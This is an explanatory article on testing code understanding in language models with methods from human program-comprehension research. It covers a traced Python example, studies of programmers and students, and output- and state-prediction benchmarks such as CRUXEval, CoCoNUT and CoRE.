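# Testing code understanding in language models with methods from program comprehension research

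## What it means to understand a program, and how researchers test it in people

Program comprehension means working out what a program does by reading its code. Psychologists and computing teachers have studied it for about half a century, mostly by showing people short programs and asking questions such as what value a variable will hold at the end, what the code is for, or which line causes a wrong result. This matters in practice because programmers spend much of their time on code that somebody else wrote. Researchers now put the same questions to large language models to learn whether a model keeps track of what a program does or answers from familiar patterns in the text. A correct answer alone rarely shows which of these a model is doing, and it doesn't always show this for people either.

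### One function, state by state

The Python function below takes a list of whole numbers. Its name gives no hint of its purpose.

```
1  def f(xs):
2      ys = xs
3      total = 0
4      for x in xs:
5          if x % 2 == 0:
6              total = total + x
7      ys.append(total)
8      return len(xs)
```

Line 2 gives the list a second name instead of copying it, so any change to `ys` also changes `xs` and the list that belongs to the caller (the code that ran `f`). Line 5 checks whether `x` is even, line 7 adds `total` to the end of the list, and `len` counts the elements.

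A program's state is the values of all its variables and data at one moment in a run. An execution trace is the sequence of states in a run, though the term also covers the sequence of lines executed. For the input `[3, 4, 6]`, the trace has a starting state and thirteen steps. Each row gives the state just after the line has run.

| Step | Line | `xs` | `ys` | `x` | `total` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
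| 0 | 1 (call) | [3, 4, 6] | – | – | – |
| 1 | 2 | [3, 4, 6] | [3, 4, 6] | – | – |
| 2 | 3 | [3, 4, 6] | [3, 4, 6] | – | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | [3, 4, 6] | [3, 4, 6] | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 (odd) | [3, 4, 6] | [3, 4, 6] | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | [3, 4, 6] | [3, 4, 6] | 4 | 0 |
| 6 | 5 (even) | [3, 4, 6] | [3, 4, 6] | 4 | 0 |
| 7 | 6 | [3, 4, 6] | [3, 4, 6] | 4 | 4 |
| 8 | 4 | [3, 4, 6] | [3, 4, 6] | 6 | 4 |
| 9 | 5 (even) | [3, 4, 6] | [3, 4, 6] | 6 | 4 |
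| 10 | 6 | [3, 4, 6] | [3, 4, 6] | 6 | 10 |
| 11 | 4 (list used up) | [3, 4, 6] | [3, 4, 6] | 6 | 10 |
| 12 | 7 | [3, 4, 6, 10] | [3, 4, 6, 10] | 6 | 10 |
| 13 | 8 (returns 4) | [3, 4, 6, 10] | [3, 4, 6, 10] | 6 | 10 |

The function returns 4, not 3, because the list has four elements when line 8 counts them. The caller's list has become `[3, 4, 6, 10]`. Programmers call a change to something outside the function a side effect.

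Small-step semantics describes the table exactly, using rules that take the line about to run and the current state, and give the next line and the next state. Step 10, for example, is the transition ⟨line 6; x = 6, total = 4⟩ → ⟨line 4; x = 6, total = 10⟩, with the list unchanged. Applying the rules repeatedly from a given input produces the trace. *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (Jin and Rinard, 2024) defines the meaning of a program as the collection of all its traces, one for each possible input, so the table above shows one of the traces that make up the meaning of `f`.

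Taken strictly, that definition draws finer distinctions than most tests need. A version of `f` that added the even numbers from right to left would pass through different states but give the same result and side effect, so most comprehension tests would count the two versions as equivalent. A reader can also work with less than the full state. Abstract interpretation means running a program on sound approximations of its values, such as a number's sign instead of the number itself. For `f`, a reader who tracks only the list's length and the fact that two names refer to the same list can find the right return value for every input without adding anything up.

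### What professional programmers take from the text

Pennington (1986), in *Stimulus Structures and Mental Representations In Expert Comprehension of Computer Programs*, distinguished five kinds of knowledge a reader can have about the same code and wrote questions for each. For `f`, an operations question would be whether `total` starts at zero. A control-flow question is about the order of execution, such as whether line 7 runs once for every element. A data-flow question is about which values affect which others, such as whether `total` influences the number returned. A state question is about what must be true at a given point, such as whether `x` is certain to be even when line 8 runs. A function question is about what the code achieves, such as whether it adds up even numbers.

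Eighty professional programmers, half working in COBOL and half in FORTRAN, studied eight fifteen-line extracts from programs in commercial use. They had four and a half minutes for each extract, split into three periods, and answered yes-or-no questions without seeing the code. They got 15% of the questions wrong on operations, 21% on control flow, 28% on data flow, 30% on state and 34% on function. Guessing would produce 50% errors, so the error rate on state was higher than one might expect from people with about ten years of professional experience. State questions also took them the longest to answer. Part of the difficulty must come from having to remember the code, since a programmer at work can look back at the listing.

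Pennington was investigating a dispute about how programmers organise code in their heads. According to one theory, they group lines by structure, into sequences, loops and branches. According to the other, developed by Elliot Soloway and colleagues, they recognise plans, which are stock patterns such as the running total, where one line sets a sum to zero and another adds to it. Plan recognition in people resembles a language model answering from familiar patterns.

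The two theories predict different reaction times. If plans organise memory, reading line 3 of `f` should speed up recognition of line 6, which is part of the same running-total plan. If structure organises memory, the larger speed-up should be for line 2, its neighbour. Pennington's programmers recognised a line 105 milliseconds faster when they had just seen a line from the same structural unit than when they had just seen one from the same plan. Pennington had expected the opposite. Among the quarter of programmers with the best comprehension scores, the gap was 237 milliseconds. But the experiment tested what people remember after a few minutes' study, and someone can remember code by its control flow without having worked through its execution.

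Forty of the same programmers later spent 45 minutes studying a 200-line program that tracked wiring space in building designs. They again did best on control flow. They then had half an hour to modify the program, after which they made fewer errors on data flow and function than on control flow. To explain the shift, Pennington borrowed a distinction from Teun van Dijk and Walter Kintsch's work on how people read prose. A reader builds a textbase, which represents the text and how its parts connect, and a situation model, which represents what the text is about. For this program, the textbase contains searches, merges and sums, while the situation model contains cables that take up room in a building.

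*Expert Programmer Comprehension of Computer Programs* (Pennington, 1986), the project's final report, describes how the best and worst readers differed. The best moved back and forth between the code and the cables it dealt with, checking their guesses about the cables against the code and their reading of the code against what would make sense for cables. The worst concentrated on one or the other. Some followed the listing in great detail but rarely asked why the program did what it did. Others jumped from a variable name to a story about the building, and a few of these stories were fanciful. `f` doesn't represent anything in the world, as the cable program does, so questions about it can test only the textbase.

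### Simulation and guesswork

A reader can work out a program's state from its text by running the program mentally. Stanley Letovsky's *Cognitive processes in program comprehension* (1987) is the usual reference for this mental simulation, and Jin and Rinard cite it to support the claim that experts trace code mentally. Letovsky had professional programmers think aloud while they worked out an unfamiliar program, sorted what they said into events such as asking a question or conjecturing a fact, and used these to build a computational model of their thinking. A later think-aloud study of experts, *An empirically-derived control structure for the process of program understanding*, found that they normally used symbolic simulation, stepping through the code with symbols in place of particular numbers, and turned to other strategies when simulation failed.

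People do not simulate all the code they read. *Mental models and software maintenance* (Letovsky, Pinto and colleagues, 1987) distinguishes programmers who systematically trace data through the whole program from those who look things up only as they need them. *Delocalized Plans and Program Comprehension* (Letovsky and Soloway, 1986) shows what can go wrong with the as-needed approach, using recordings of six professionals modifying a personnel database program of about 300 lines of Fortran. Each had 90 minutes to add a command for restoring deleted records, and three finished.

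Four of the six programmers visibly stumbled over one line, which set the variable `IREC` to 0 at the end of the routine for deleting a record. `IREC` held the position of the current record, and the documentation explained that 0 meant no such record existed. The line's real purpose was to switch off, for one command, a shortcut elsewhere in the program that reused the previous record when the user asked for the same name twice. One programmer traced the value forward through the code until he found this. Another, with more experience, decided at once that the pointer was 0 because the record was gone, which fit the documentation but was wrong. His new version of the program ran a needless search whenever a user restored a record straight after deleting it.

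Both men could have said what value `IREC` held when the routine ended. A questioner would have had to ask what happened next, in another part of the program, to distinguish the one who had traced the value from the one who had accepted a plausible explanation. Six people are too few to show how common such errors are, and Letovsky and Soloway say that recordings of this kind rarely allow counting.

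### Tracing, explaining and writing

Studies of students have measured how tracing relates to other programming skills. This work grew out of a 2001 study in which an international group found that most beginners could not write a simple program after their first courses. The group suspected weak problem-solving. In 2004 Raymond Lister and colleagues questioned that explanation. They gave students multiple-choice questions that needed no problem-solving, such as what value a variable holds after a piece of code runs. About a quarter of the students did no better than guessing, which suggested that some of those who could not write programs could not follow them either.

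In *Relationships between reading, tracing and writing skills in introductory programming*, Lopez, Whalley and colleagues (2008) analysed 38 students' answers to an end-of-semester Java exam. The students averaged 77% on tracing code without loops and 48% on tracing code with them. In one of the loop questions, the code kept the largest number it had met so far, starting from zero, and students had to give the result for two short lists. They averaged 32% on it. They averaged 40% on explaining code in plain English, where stating the code's purpose earned more marks than a line-by-line account, and 37% on writing code.

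Lopez and colleagues first subtracted each student's general ability, which they estimated from an essay question. Skill at tracing loops then correlated with skill at writing code at 0.63, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The correlation for tracing code without loops was 0.30, which did not reach their threshold for significance. Skill at explaining code correlated with writing at 0.56. Loop tracing alone accounts for 39% of the variation in writing marks and explaining alone for 31%, but together they account for only 46%, so much of the variation they account for is the same.

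Lopez and colleagues point out that these results don't prove that learning to trace code makes people better at writing it. The estimates are also imprecise because they come from only 38 students. Lister, Fidge and Teague repeated the exercise at another university, with students who had learned Python, and again found significant relationships between the skills (*Further evidence of a relationship between explaining, tracing and writing skills*, 2009). An earlier study had found that students who traced less than half of the code correctly could not usually explain similar code. In *Surely We Must Learn to Read before We Learn to Write!*, Simon, Lopez and colleagues noticed weaker students who seemed to write code better than they read it, but neither a second set of exam papers nor the statistics confirmed this impression.

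A teacher can treat a good mark on loop tracing as some evidence that a student will explain and write code well. This inference is much less safe for a language model. The model has learned from huge amounts of finished code and explanations, and may have learned to produce one without the other in ways that no student would.

### How a language model handles a program

A language model predicts text one token at a time. Tokens are words, pieces of words or symbols, and a model might split `total = total + x` into five of them. The model assigns a probability to each token given the ones before it, so that the probability of a whole text is the product

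Pr(t₁) × Pr(t₂ | t₁) × … × Pr(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁),

as Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2025), in *How do Humans and LLMs Process Confusing Code?*, set it out. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the tokens which really come next get higher probabilities. To produce an answer, the model picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats.

To predict the next token, the model turns each token it has read into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new vector for the token from its current vector and those of the tokens before it. A token's vector after a given layer is called a hidden state. In the small model that Jin and Rinard trained on programs for steering a robot, a hidden state has 1,024 numbers. The model's design doesn't reserve a place for `total` or for the fact that `xs` and `ys` refer to the same list. If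 the model keeps track of such things, it has learned during training to encode them somewhere in those numbers.

A model can also keep track of a program's state in writing. When it answers directly, it reads `f` and the input, and its next token is 4. It has a fixed number of layers to work through the thirteen steps of the trace or find a way around them. When it reasons in writing, it first writes out steps such as "x is 4, so total is 4", and every later token can draw on them. The text records the program's state outside the model, much like pencil marks beside a listing. Written reasoning makes long traces easier, but it also makes a correct answer harder to interpret, because the model may have relied on the text to track state that the tester hoped it was tracking internally.

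### What a working semantic model should deliver

One hypothesis is that models trained only on text produce their answers from surface correlations in that text. Jin and Rinard trace this hypothesis to Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. The alternative is that a model has a working semantic model, an internal representation of what a program does. This representation tracks the program's state, and the model uses it to answer questions about the program. If a model has something like this, four things should follow.

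1. Correct intermediate states. For `[3, 4, 6]`, `total` should be 4 after step 7 as well as 10 at the end.
2. Correct answers across inputs, since the meaning of a program covers all its runs.
3. Answers that follow meaning and not wording. Renaming `total` to `product` should change nothing. Replacing `ys = xs` with `ys = list(xs)`, which makes a real copy, should change the returned value from 4 to 3 and leave the caller's list as it was.
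4. An internal state that the answer depends on, so that a change to that state changes the answer to match.

Success on any one of these does not establish the others. For example, someone who mistakenly thinks that `f` returns the first even number in a list would correctly predict that it returns 4 for `[3, 4, 6]`. The input `[3, 6, 8]` exposes the mistake, because `f` still returns 4 but the first even number is 6.

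Testing return values on more inputs does not rule out every shortcut. `f` always returns one more than the length of the list it receives, so a model that used "length plus one" would score 100% on return values without computing a sum. It would fail if asked for the value of `total` at step 7, or for the contents of the caller's list afterwards. A correct trace for one input shows the intermediate steps but covers only a single run, and the model may have been trained on a very similar one.

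A model can also give consistent answers when code is reworded without understanding the code. If it thinks line 2 makes a copy, it will wrongly answer 3 whatever the variables are called. Failing after variables are renamed doesn't prove that a model lacks understanding either, because experienced programmers also rely on conventions and slow down when code breaks them.

Examining a model's hidden states does not remove the problem. A probe, a small classifier trained to read a property from hidden states, might recover `total = 10` even though the model ignores that sum and answers the question about the return value by computing "length plus one". An intervention, a deliberate change to a hidden state, can show that an answer depends on some internal count of the list's elements, but not that the count is right for other programs, or even for other inputs to `f`.

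People can also pass a test without understanding the code. Abdelsalam and colleagues cite a study in which programmers correctly guessed what code would do from cues such as test outputs, even though their mental picture of the code was wrong. The researchers discovered this because the participants were thinking aloud. The closest equivalent for a language model is its written reasoning, but a model can write a correct trace even if its hidden states did not follow the same steps to the answer.

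## Predicting outputs and tracing execution

In output prediction, a model must say what a program returns for a given input without running it. This is the easiest comprehension test to set up, because a Python interpreter supplies the correct answers. Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021) tried it on a 137-billion-parameter Google model in *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*. They took their questions from MBPP, a set of 974 short Python problems they had commissioned, each with a description, a solution and three test cases.

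The model wrote working solutions to 59.6% of the problems when given 80 attempts at each. When shown a correct solution and one test input, it predicted the output only 16.4% of the time. It scored 27.2% when given two examples of other inputs and their outputs instead of the code, and only 28.8% when given both. Austin and colleagues concluded that the model was in some sense not reading the code. When they required correct predictions on two inputs for each function, the code-only score fell to 8.6%, so about half of the model's apparent successes did not carry over to a second input.

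### CRUXEval

Most later work uses the CRUXEval benchmark or borrows its design. Gu, Rozière and colleagues (2024) wanted its programs to be simple enough for a good programmer to follow in a minute or so without taking notes. They generated them with Code Llama 34B, a Meta model for writing code. Each prompt named one of 69 standard Python operations on strings, lists or dictionaries and asked for a function that used it, along with five test inputs. This produced 102,000 functions and 489,306 pairs of inputs and outputs.

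Gu and colleagues then removed functions that were shorter than 75 characters or longer than 300, behaved randomly, or took more than two seconds to run. They also removed nearly all arithmetic beyond small whole numbers, because they wanted to test whether a model could follow code, and a model that fails at long multiplication may still be able to do that. They drew 800 functions at random from the rest, each 3 to 13 lines long.

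A script marks each answer by running `assert f(input) == answer`, so differences in spacing don't matter. The score is the average share of correct answers over repeated attempts. The choice of 800 functions alone introduces a standard error of about 1.5 points, so a gap of one or two points between models is weak evidence that one is better.

In January 2024 GPT-4 scored 63% when it answered directly and 82% when it reasoned in writing first. The best open models scored 44% when answering directly. One of GPT-4's direct answers shows the kind of mistake the benchmark can catch. The function takes a list, counts its elements, and then loops over positions counted from the end, appending the element at each position to the same list. Each addition moves the end of the list, so "third from the end" refers to a different element after each pass. For `[2, 6, 1, 3, 1]` the function returns `[2,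 6, 1, 3, 1, 6, 3, 6, 6]`. GPT-4 answered `[2, 6, 1, 3, 1, 6, 1, 3, 1]`, repeating the last four elements, which would be correct if the list stayed the same while the loop read from it.

Newer models may have been trained on these 800 functions, which have been public since January 2024. This is one reason researchers also test altered versions. Because a returned value contains little information, a model may also predict it with a shortcut, such as "length plus one" for the earlier function `f`.

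### Listing the lines

In *CoCoNUT*, Beger and Dutta (2025) give a model code with numbered lines and a function call, and ask it to list the lines in the order they run. For example, the correct answer for a function `f` with the input `[3, 4, 6]` is 2, 3, 4, 5, 4, 5, 6, 4, 5, 6, 4, 7, 8. The programs are the reference solutions to 161 problems from HumanEval, a widely used test of writing short Python functions. Python's tracing tool recorded the correct line orders for 1,083 runs.

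A trace counts as correct only if every line number is right, and a problem counts as solved only if all its traces are. A second measure gives partial credit. If A is the predicted trace, B the correct one and M the number of entries in the stretches that match, then

S(A, B) = 2M / (|A| + |B|),

which is 1 for a perfect trace and 0 for one with nothing in common.

When models answered directly in tests published in January 2025, Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 47.0% of the problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 41.0% and GPT-4o 21.2%. Gemini got 65.7% of individual traces right, averaged by problem. The stronger models did much worse on traces longer than 25 lines, and past 40 lines hardly any model produced a usable trace. On a separate set of recursive programs, no model got more than 3% of traces right. Some of these errors had more to do with the format than the code. For example, GPT-4o often listed the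 lines that define a function's name and arguments, although the prompt told it not to.

A correct list of lines shows that the model judged every branch correctly, but the list doesn't include the values. The lines that `f` executes depend only on which elements are even, so the input `[7, 2, 2]` produces the same list as `[3, 4, 6]`, although the total is 4 instead of 10.

Beger and Dutta also tested whether a model is best at tracing the programs it can write. They used Llama 3.1 70B, which solved 80.4% of the HumanEval problems, and ranked the problems once by how many tests the model's own solution failed and once by how closely the model traced the reference solution. The two rankings had almost no correlation, at 0.06 for direct answers and −0.05 with written reasoning.

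The correlation of 0.63 that Lopez and colleagues found between loop tracing and code writing in students measures something different from the figure for Llama. It compares people and shows that students who trace well tend to write well, whereas the Llama figure compares problems within one model and shows that those that are harder for it to write are no harder for it to trace. Both patterns could hold in the same class of students. A fairer comparison is across models, and Gu and colleagues found that models with higher HumanEval scores tended to do better on CRUXEval. The exceptions were models fine-tuned (trained further on a narrower set of data) on material generated by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. For example, WizardCoder 34B, which was fine-tuned from Code Llama 34B, scored 73.2% on HumanEval, up from 53.7%, but did no better at predicting outputs.

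### Right outputs with wrong states

*CoRE* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, April 2026) is a benchmark that tests language models on values in the middle of a program's run. It contains 255 solutions to 60 programming problems and 243 questions about moments in their execution, such as what a variable holds just after a loop stops early. Language models wrote the questions from recorded traces, and human experts checked them.

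The benchmark gives a model a score of 1 on a problem if it predicts every output of every solution correctly, and 0 otherwise. It multiplies this score by the share of the problem's state questions that the model answers correctly, then averages the results over all problems. Dividing that average by the share of problems with a score of 1 gives a more useful measure here, the average share of state questions the model answered correctly on problems where all its outputs were right.

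| Model | All outputs right, direct | State questions right on those problems, direct | All outputs right, written reasoning | State questions right on those problems, written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84.6% | 19% | 87.9% | 63% |
| o3 | 83.5% | 11% | 82.4% | 66% |
| Claude 4.5 | 65.9% | 60% | 68.1% | 64% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.0% | 72% | 64.8% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 41.8% | 29% | 51.7% | 64% |

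Gao and colleagues call this pattern superficial execution, meaning that models reach correct outputs without working out the states in between. There are reasons to be cautious about the striking figures for GPT-5 and o3. These two models were the best at outputs and the worst at states, but a change of prompt more than tripled their scores on the state questions, even though both normally reason before answering whether or not the prompt asks for it. With written reasoning, five models of quite different ability scored between 63% and 66%, which looks more like a ceiling set by the questions or the marking than a shared limit on understanding. The number of problems is also unclear, since the paper's percentages fit a count of 91 better than 60.

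*Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (Chen, Bucur and colleagues, October 2026) supports the same general point with larger programs and newer models. It uses 400 cases built from 371 Python and C++ programs, most of them programming contest solutions. Each case has four tasks. The model predicts the final output for an input that makes the program run briefly, then for one that makes it run longer. For the longer run, it also predicts the values of several variables at a set point inside a loop, and again just after the loop ends. The model gets each task in a fresh session, with no tools and no way to run code.

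In one case the program reads a string of 0s and 1s and keeps two counts, a and b. Reading a 0 changes (a, b) to (1, a + b), and reading a 1 changes it to (b, a + 1). After each character the program adds the new b to a running sum. The short input has 5 characters. The long input has 1,002 characters, alternating between 0 and 1, and gives a final sum of 251,502. After 501 characters the sum is 63,250 and b is 500.

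The table gives the percentage of correct answers on each task, counting missing responses as wrong. "High" and "off" are reasoning settings, though for GPT-5.6 Sol "off" means the lowest setting available.

| Model and reasoning setting | Short run, output | Long run, output | State inside loop | State after loop | Right long-run outputs with wrong state inside loop (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
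| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | 93.0 | 77.0 | 65.5 | 63.5 | 15% |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro, high | 91.5 | 71.0 | 52.8 | 39.8 | 26% |
| GLM-5.3, high | 87.2 | 64.5 | 36.2 | 33.2 | 44% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, high | 82.0 | 44.2 | 16.5 | 14.5 | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, off | 46.2 | 32.5 | 7.5 | 11.8 | 77% |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro, off | 19.2 | 14.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 98% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, off | 12.2 | 13.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100% |

The last column can be calculated from the others because every task uses the same 400 cases. With high reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol got 308 long-run outputs right but only 262 of the states inside the loop. So it got the state wrong in at least 46 of the 308 cases where its output was right, or 15%. The share is higher if it got the state right in any case where its output was wrong.

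Part of the gap arises because a state answer has several values that must all be right, while a program's output may be a single word that is easy to guess. The model also answers each question separately, so it may get the state wrong and then get the output right by working carefully. The column therefore measures how far a score on outputs overstates the ability to report states. It doesn't prove that the model was tracking the state incorrectly when it produced the right output.

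A model can also reach a correct output without tracing the execution. In the example with 0s and 1s, the sum rises by 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on at successive 0s, and by 2 at every 1. With 501 of each, it comes to 2 × (0 + 1 + … + 500) + 2 × 501 = 251,502. Someone who spots the pattern can replace 1,002 updates with one line of arithmetic. The same formula gives the sum partway through the loop, provided the reader counts exactly how many characters have been processed. Chen and colleagues point out that one cannot tell from their scores whether a model simulates the loop, finds a formula or recognises the algorithm. Finding the formula is hardly a failure to understand the program, and many programmers would prefer it.

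Traces that a model writes before its answer allow a more direct count of right answers reached through mistaken steps. In *What I Cannot Execute, I Do Not Understand*, Armengol-Estapé, Carbonneaux and colleagues (2025) trained the small model Llama 3.1 8B to write out the state after every line and then the result. On CRUXEval, it got 78.7% of outputs right, and 75.5% of its traces were entirely correct, so about 4% of its right outputs followed a trace with a mistake. On MBPP functions with nested loops, the figure was about 8% for their best-scoring version. These rates are far lower than those in the tables, as expected when the model bases its answer on the states it has just written.

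### How errors add up over a long trace

Suppose a model gets each step of a trace right with probability p, and errors at different steps are independent. The probability that all n steps are right is then pⁿ. At 98% per step, the model gets the entire 13-step trace of `f` right 77% of the time, a 50-step trace 36% of the time, and a 100-step trace 13% of the time.

One failed long trace is therefore weak evidence that a model cannot track a program's state. Suppose one model has learned every rule of Python but makes a mistake on 2% of steps, and another cannot track state at all. On a 50-step trace, the first fails 64% of the time and the second almost always fails, so the second is only about 1.6 times as likely to fail. A complete and correct trace is much stronger evidence that a model can track state, because a model without that ability would almost never produce one unless it had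 seen the run before.

Armengol-Estapé and colleagues measured accuracy on both individual states and whole runs. One version of their model predicted 96.3% of individual states correctly on CRUXEval, where its runs averaged 8.3 lines. If its errors were independent, it would get 0.963^8.3, or 73%, of whole runs right, and it got 73.3%. Treating errors as independent therefore works well for short functions.

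A per-step accuracy like 96.3% averages over steps the model almost never gets wrong and steps it often gets wrong, so it doesn't reliably predict performance on long runs. The same model version had to trace a binary counter, a program that repeats a few simple operations, for nine different inputs. With the input 3,038, it got 14,055 states in a row right. If every step had a 96.3% chance of being right, the chance of this would be effectively zero, and even a 50% chance would require 99.995% accuracy per step. Many of the CRUXEval errors came from finding the character at a given position in a string, which is hard for a model because its tokens don't line up with characters. Tracing the counter doesn't involve that operation.

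The results on the counter also show how little one failure proves. The model's only mistake in the nine runs was on the input 2,620, which is smaller than the input it traced perfectly.

Results from Chen and colleagues also fit poorly with a constant risk of error at every step. Longer inputs made outputs harder to predict. Across 2,397 paired comparisons on the same Python code, 528 answers went from right to wrong and 147 from wrong to right. But the longer inputs also changed the numbers and the branches taken. In an exploratory analysis that controlled for the model, the task and how much data the program held, doubling the length of a trace raised the odds of an error by about 5%, and the uncertainty range included zero effect. With a constant, independent risk at each step, doubling the trace would cut a 90% success rate to 81%, which more than doubles the odds of an error.

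A tester can tell slips from missing knowledge by looking at where traces go wrong. The tester can give the model the correct state before each step and ask only for the next one, so that early errors don't affect later answers. Slips will occur in different places from one attempt to the next, while a model with a wrong rule, such as treating `ys = xs` as making a copy, will fail at the same kind of line each time.

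### What written reasoning changes

Most of the highest scores so far come from models that reason in writing before they answer. Averaged over all four tasks in the October 2026 study, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 24.5% with reasoning off to 74.8% with high reasoning. DeepSeek-V4 Pro's rose from 8.6% to 63.8%, and Qwen3.8-27B's from 6.3% to 39.3%. These gains are all large, but their sizes aren't strictly comparable because the amount of computation used at the "high" setting differs between providers.

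A model that writes down each state can work through a program one rule at a time. To get past step 10 in the trace of `f`, it needs to read that `x` is 6 and `total` is 4, look at line 6, and write 10. These written steps follow small-step semantics. A model with reliable rules for single lines could in principle trace a program of any length this way, without forming an internal representation of the whole program.

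Armengol-Estapé and colleagues used an extreme version of this idea in their "dynamic scratchpad", which produced the run of 14,055 correct states. At each step, the model sees only the code and the current state, and writes the next state. Everything that carries over between steps is therefore in the text, including how many times each loop has run. Llama 3.1 8B got only 10.6% of these states right before training, so training did teach a skill, but that skill is applying one rule to the current state.

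A student can understand Python and still use a pencil to trace a loop, but the trace doesn't show whether the student could say what the program is for. Pennington's programmers made most of their errors on questions about function, and a reader who works line by line can finish a perfect trace without being able to answer such questions. A direct answer, given without a written trace, is better evidence about a model's hidden states, even though direct scores are lower.

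Written reasoning doesn't always help. In CoCoNUT it raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's score only from 47.0% to 47.2% and lowered GPT-4o's from 21.2% to 16.8%. The answer there is a list of executed lines, which is already a written record of the run, so a model that answers directly probably gets much of the benefit of reasoning. Reasoning can also lead weaker models away from a correct answer. Gu and colleagues found many CRUXEval functions that Code Llama and GPT-3.5 got right when they answered directly but wrong after reasoning, and few such functions for GPT-4. Even GPT-4 failed all ten attempts on 54 functions when it reasoned in writing, and on one of them it concluded that 6,173 is less than 1,000.

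### Training on traces

Ordinary training data contains a lot of code but very little about what happens when the code runs, so several groups have tried adding execution traces. The largest effort is Code World Model, an open model with 32 billion parameters from Meta's FAIR CodeGen Team (*CWM*, 2025). Its training data included runs of more than 120 million Python functions, written as alternating program states and executed lines. In a test with an 8-billion-parameter version, adding these traces raised the CRUXEval output score from 44.6% to 73.9%.

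Armengol-Estapé and colleagues compared two ways of fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B, which initially scored 37.8% on CRUXEval output prediction. Fine-tuning it to give outputs directly raised its score to 49.3%. Fine-tuning it to write the intermediate program states first raised the score to between 73% and 80%, depending on the format, as long as it wrote one line's state at a time. Most of the gain in that experiment came from writing out the states.

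Later work suggests that trace training can also improve a model's predictions when it doesn't write out each step. In *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (March 2026), Beck, Gehring and colleagues trained models to imitate a debugger, the tool programmers use to pause a program and inspect its variables. The model receives a state and a command, such as "run to the end of this function", and predicts the state when the program next stops, skipping everything in between. They fine-tuned Code World Model on 50 billion tokens of this data. It then predicted the results of CRUXEval functions from the start of the function, without intermediate steps, with 77.9% accuracy, or 83.2% when the prompt also identified the line that would return the result. The original Code World Model scored 58.1% with its own trace format.

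These functions are short, and Beck and colleagues found that accuracy fell as the model had to skip a larger share of the run. Their models predicted the next line well, and most errors were in the values of variables. Even so, 83.2% in a single jump is well above the 63% that GPT-4 achieved directly in January 2024. A model that makes this jump must compute the result, or find a shortcut to it, without writing down the states along the way.

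Better tracing has brought little improvement in writing or repairing code. Training on traces raised the CRUXEval score of the 8-billion-parameter version of Code World Model by 29 points, but the model scored 18.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, compared with 18.6% without the traces. When Armengol-Estapé and colleagues mixed their best trace format into general training on code, the HumanEval score rose from 56.7% to 58.5%.

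Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) doubt that traces help much even with predicting outputs. In their EMNLP study, *Do Code Semantics Help?*, they fine-tuned three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on examples of bugs and their fixes, with and without traces, and compared five trace formats. Without traces, the models scored 56.6%, 54.0% and 57.5% on CRUXEval outputs. With the best format for each model, they scored 58.1%, 58.0% and 58.2%, but some formats lowered scores. The researchers also put traces in the prompt while a model revised its own code or chose between several attempts, and the traces did not help in 36 of 56 comparisons.

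These results conflict less with the others than they seem to. Wang and colleagues used traces as explanations accompanying bug fixes, in training sets of 20 to 33 million tokens. Beck and colleagues trained their models only to predict states, using more than a thousand times as much data. Output prediction seems to improve little when a modest number of traces is added to another task, but a lot with a very large number of examples of output prediction itself.

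The skill may carry over so weakly to writing code partly because these comparisons all used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. When Austin and colleagues fine-tuned their models to predict outputs in 2021, the 8-billion-parameter model got no better at writing programs, but the 137-billion-parameter model solved about 3.6% more problems.

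## Predicting side effects, exceptions and the inputs behind a result

A model can also predict the correct return value while being wrong about side effects. If someone edits line 5 of `f` to select odd numbers instead of even ones, the function still returns 4 for `[3, 4, 6]`, but the caller's list now ends in 3 instead of 10. A test of return values can't distinguish a model that noticed the edit from one that didn't.

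Return values do expose some mistakes about side effects. A reader who thinks that line 2 makes a copy will wrongly answer 3, but the mistake shows only because line 8 measures the list. If line 8 returned `total`, the same reader would correctly answer 10 and the mistake would stay hidden.

A tester can change the question to test for side effects, either by asking what the caller's list contains after the call or by running `f` twice on the same list and asking for both results. The first call returns 4 and leaves `[3, 4, 6, 10]`. The second adds up 4, 6 and 10, appends 20 and returns 5. Someone who thinks the list was copied will say 3 both times, and someone who applies "length plus one" without noticing that the list has grown will say 4 both times. A tester can also ask whether a function is pure, meaning that its result depends only on its arguments and it changes nothing outside itself.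 `f` is not pure because it appends to the caller's list.

### Two names for one list

There is little direct evidence on whether models predict side effects. Most of it concerns aliasing, where two names refer to the same data, as `xs` and `ys` do in `f`.

Laneve, Spanò and colleagues (2025) report the most relevant Python experiment in *Assessing Code Understanding in LLMs*. They rewrote 11 small programs without changing their behaviour, by adding variables that copied the value of existing ones, disguising constants as calculations, or doing both. Seven chatbots available in early 2025 then judged whether each version was equivalent to the original. They were right 76.4% of the time about disguised constants, 69.2% about extra variables and 49.4% about the combination.

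The extra variables seemed to confuse the chatbots more in programs that worked on lists and arrays. Laneve and colleagues suggest that the chatbots treated `B = A` as copying a list, and report that only Claude Sonnet and DeepSeek showed some ability to distinguish a copy from a second name for the same list. This explanation is plausible because, if `B = A` made a copy, later changes to `B` would not affect `A`, and the rewritten program would behave differently. A chatbot that applied this wrong rule should therefore answer "not equivalent".

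The chatbots leaned towards judging altered code as broken. When a prompt mixed equivalent and broken versions without explaining the edits, they identified 93.5% of the broken ones but only 54.4% of the equivalent ones. A bias against unfamiliar code can therefore produce the same errors as a misunderstanding of assignment. Asking for the contents of `A` after a change to `B` would distinguish these two causes.

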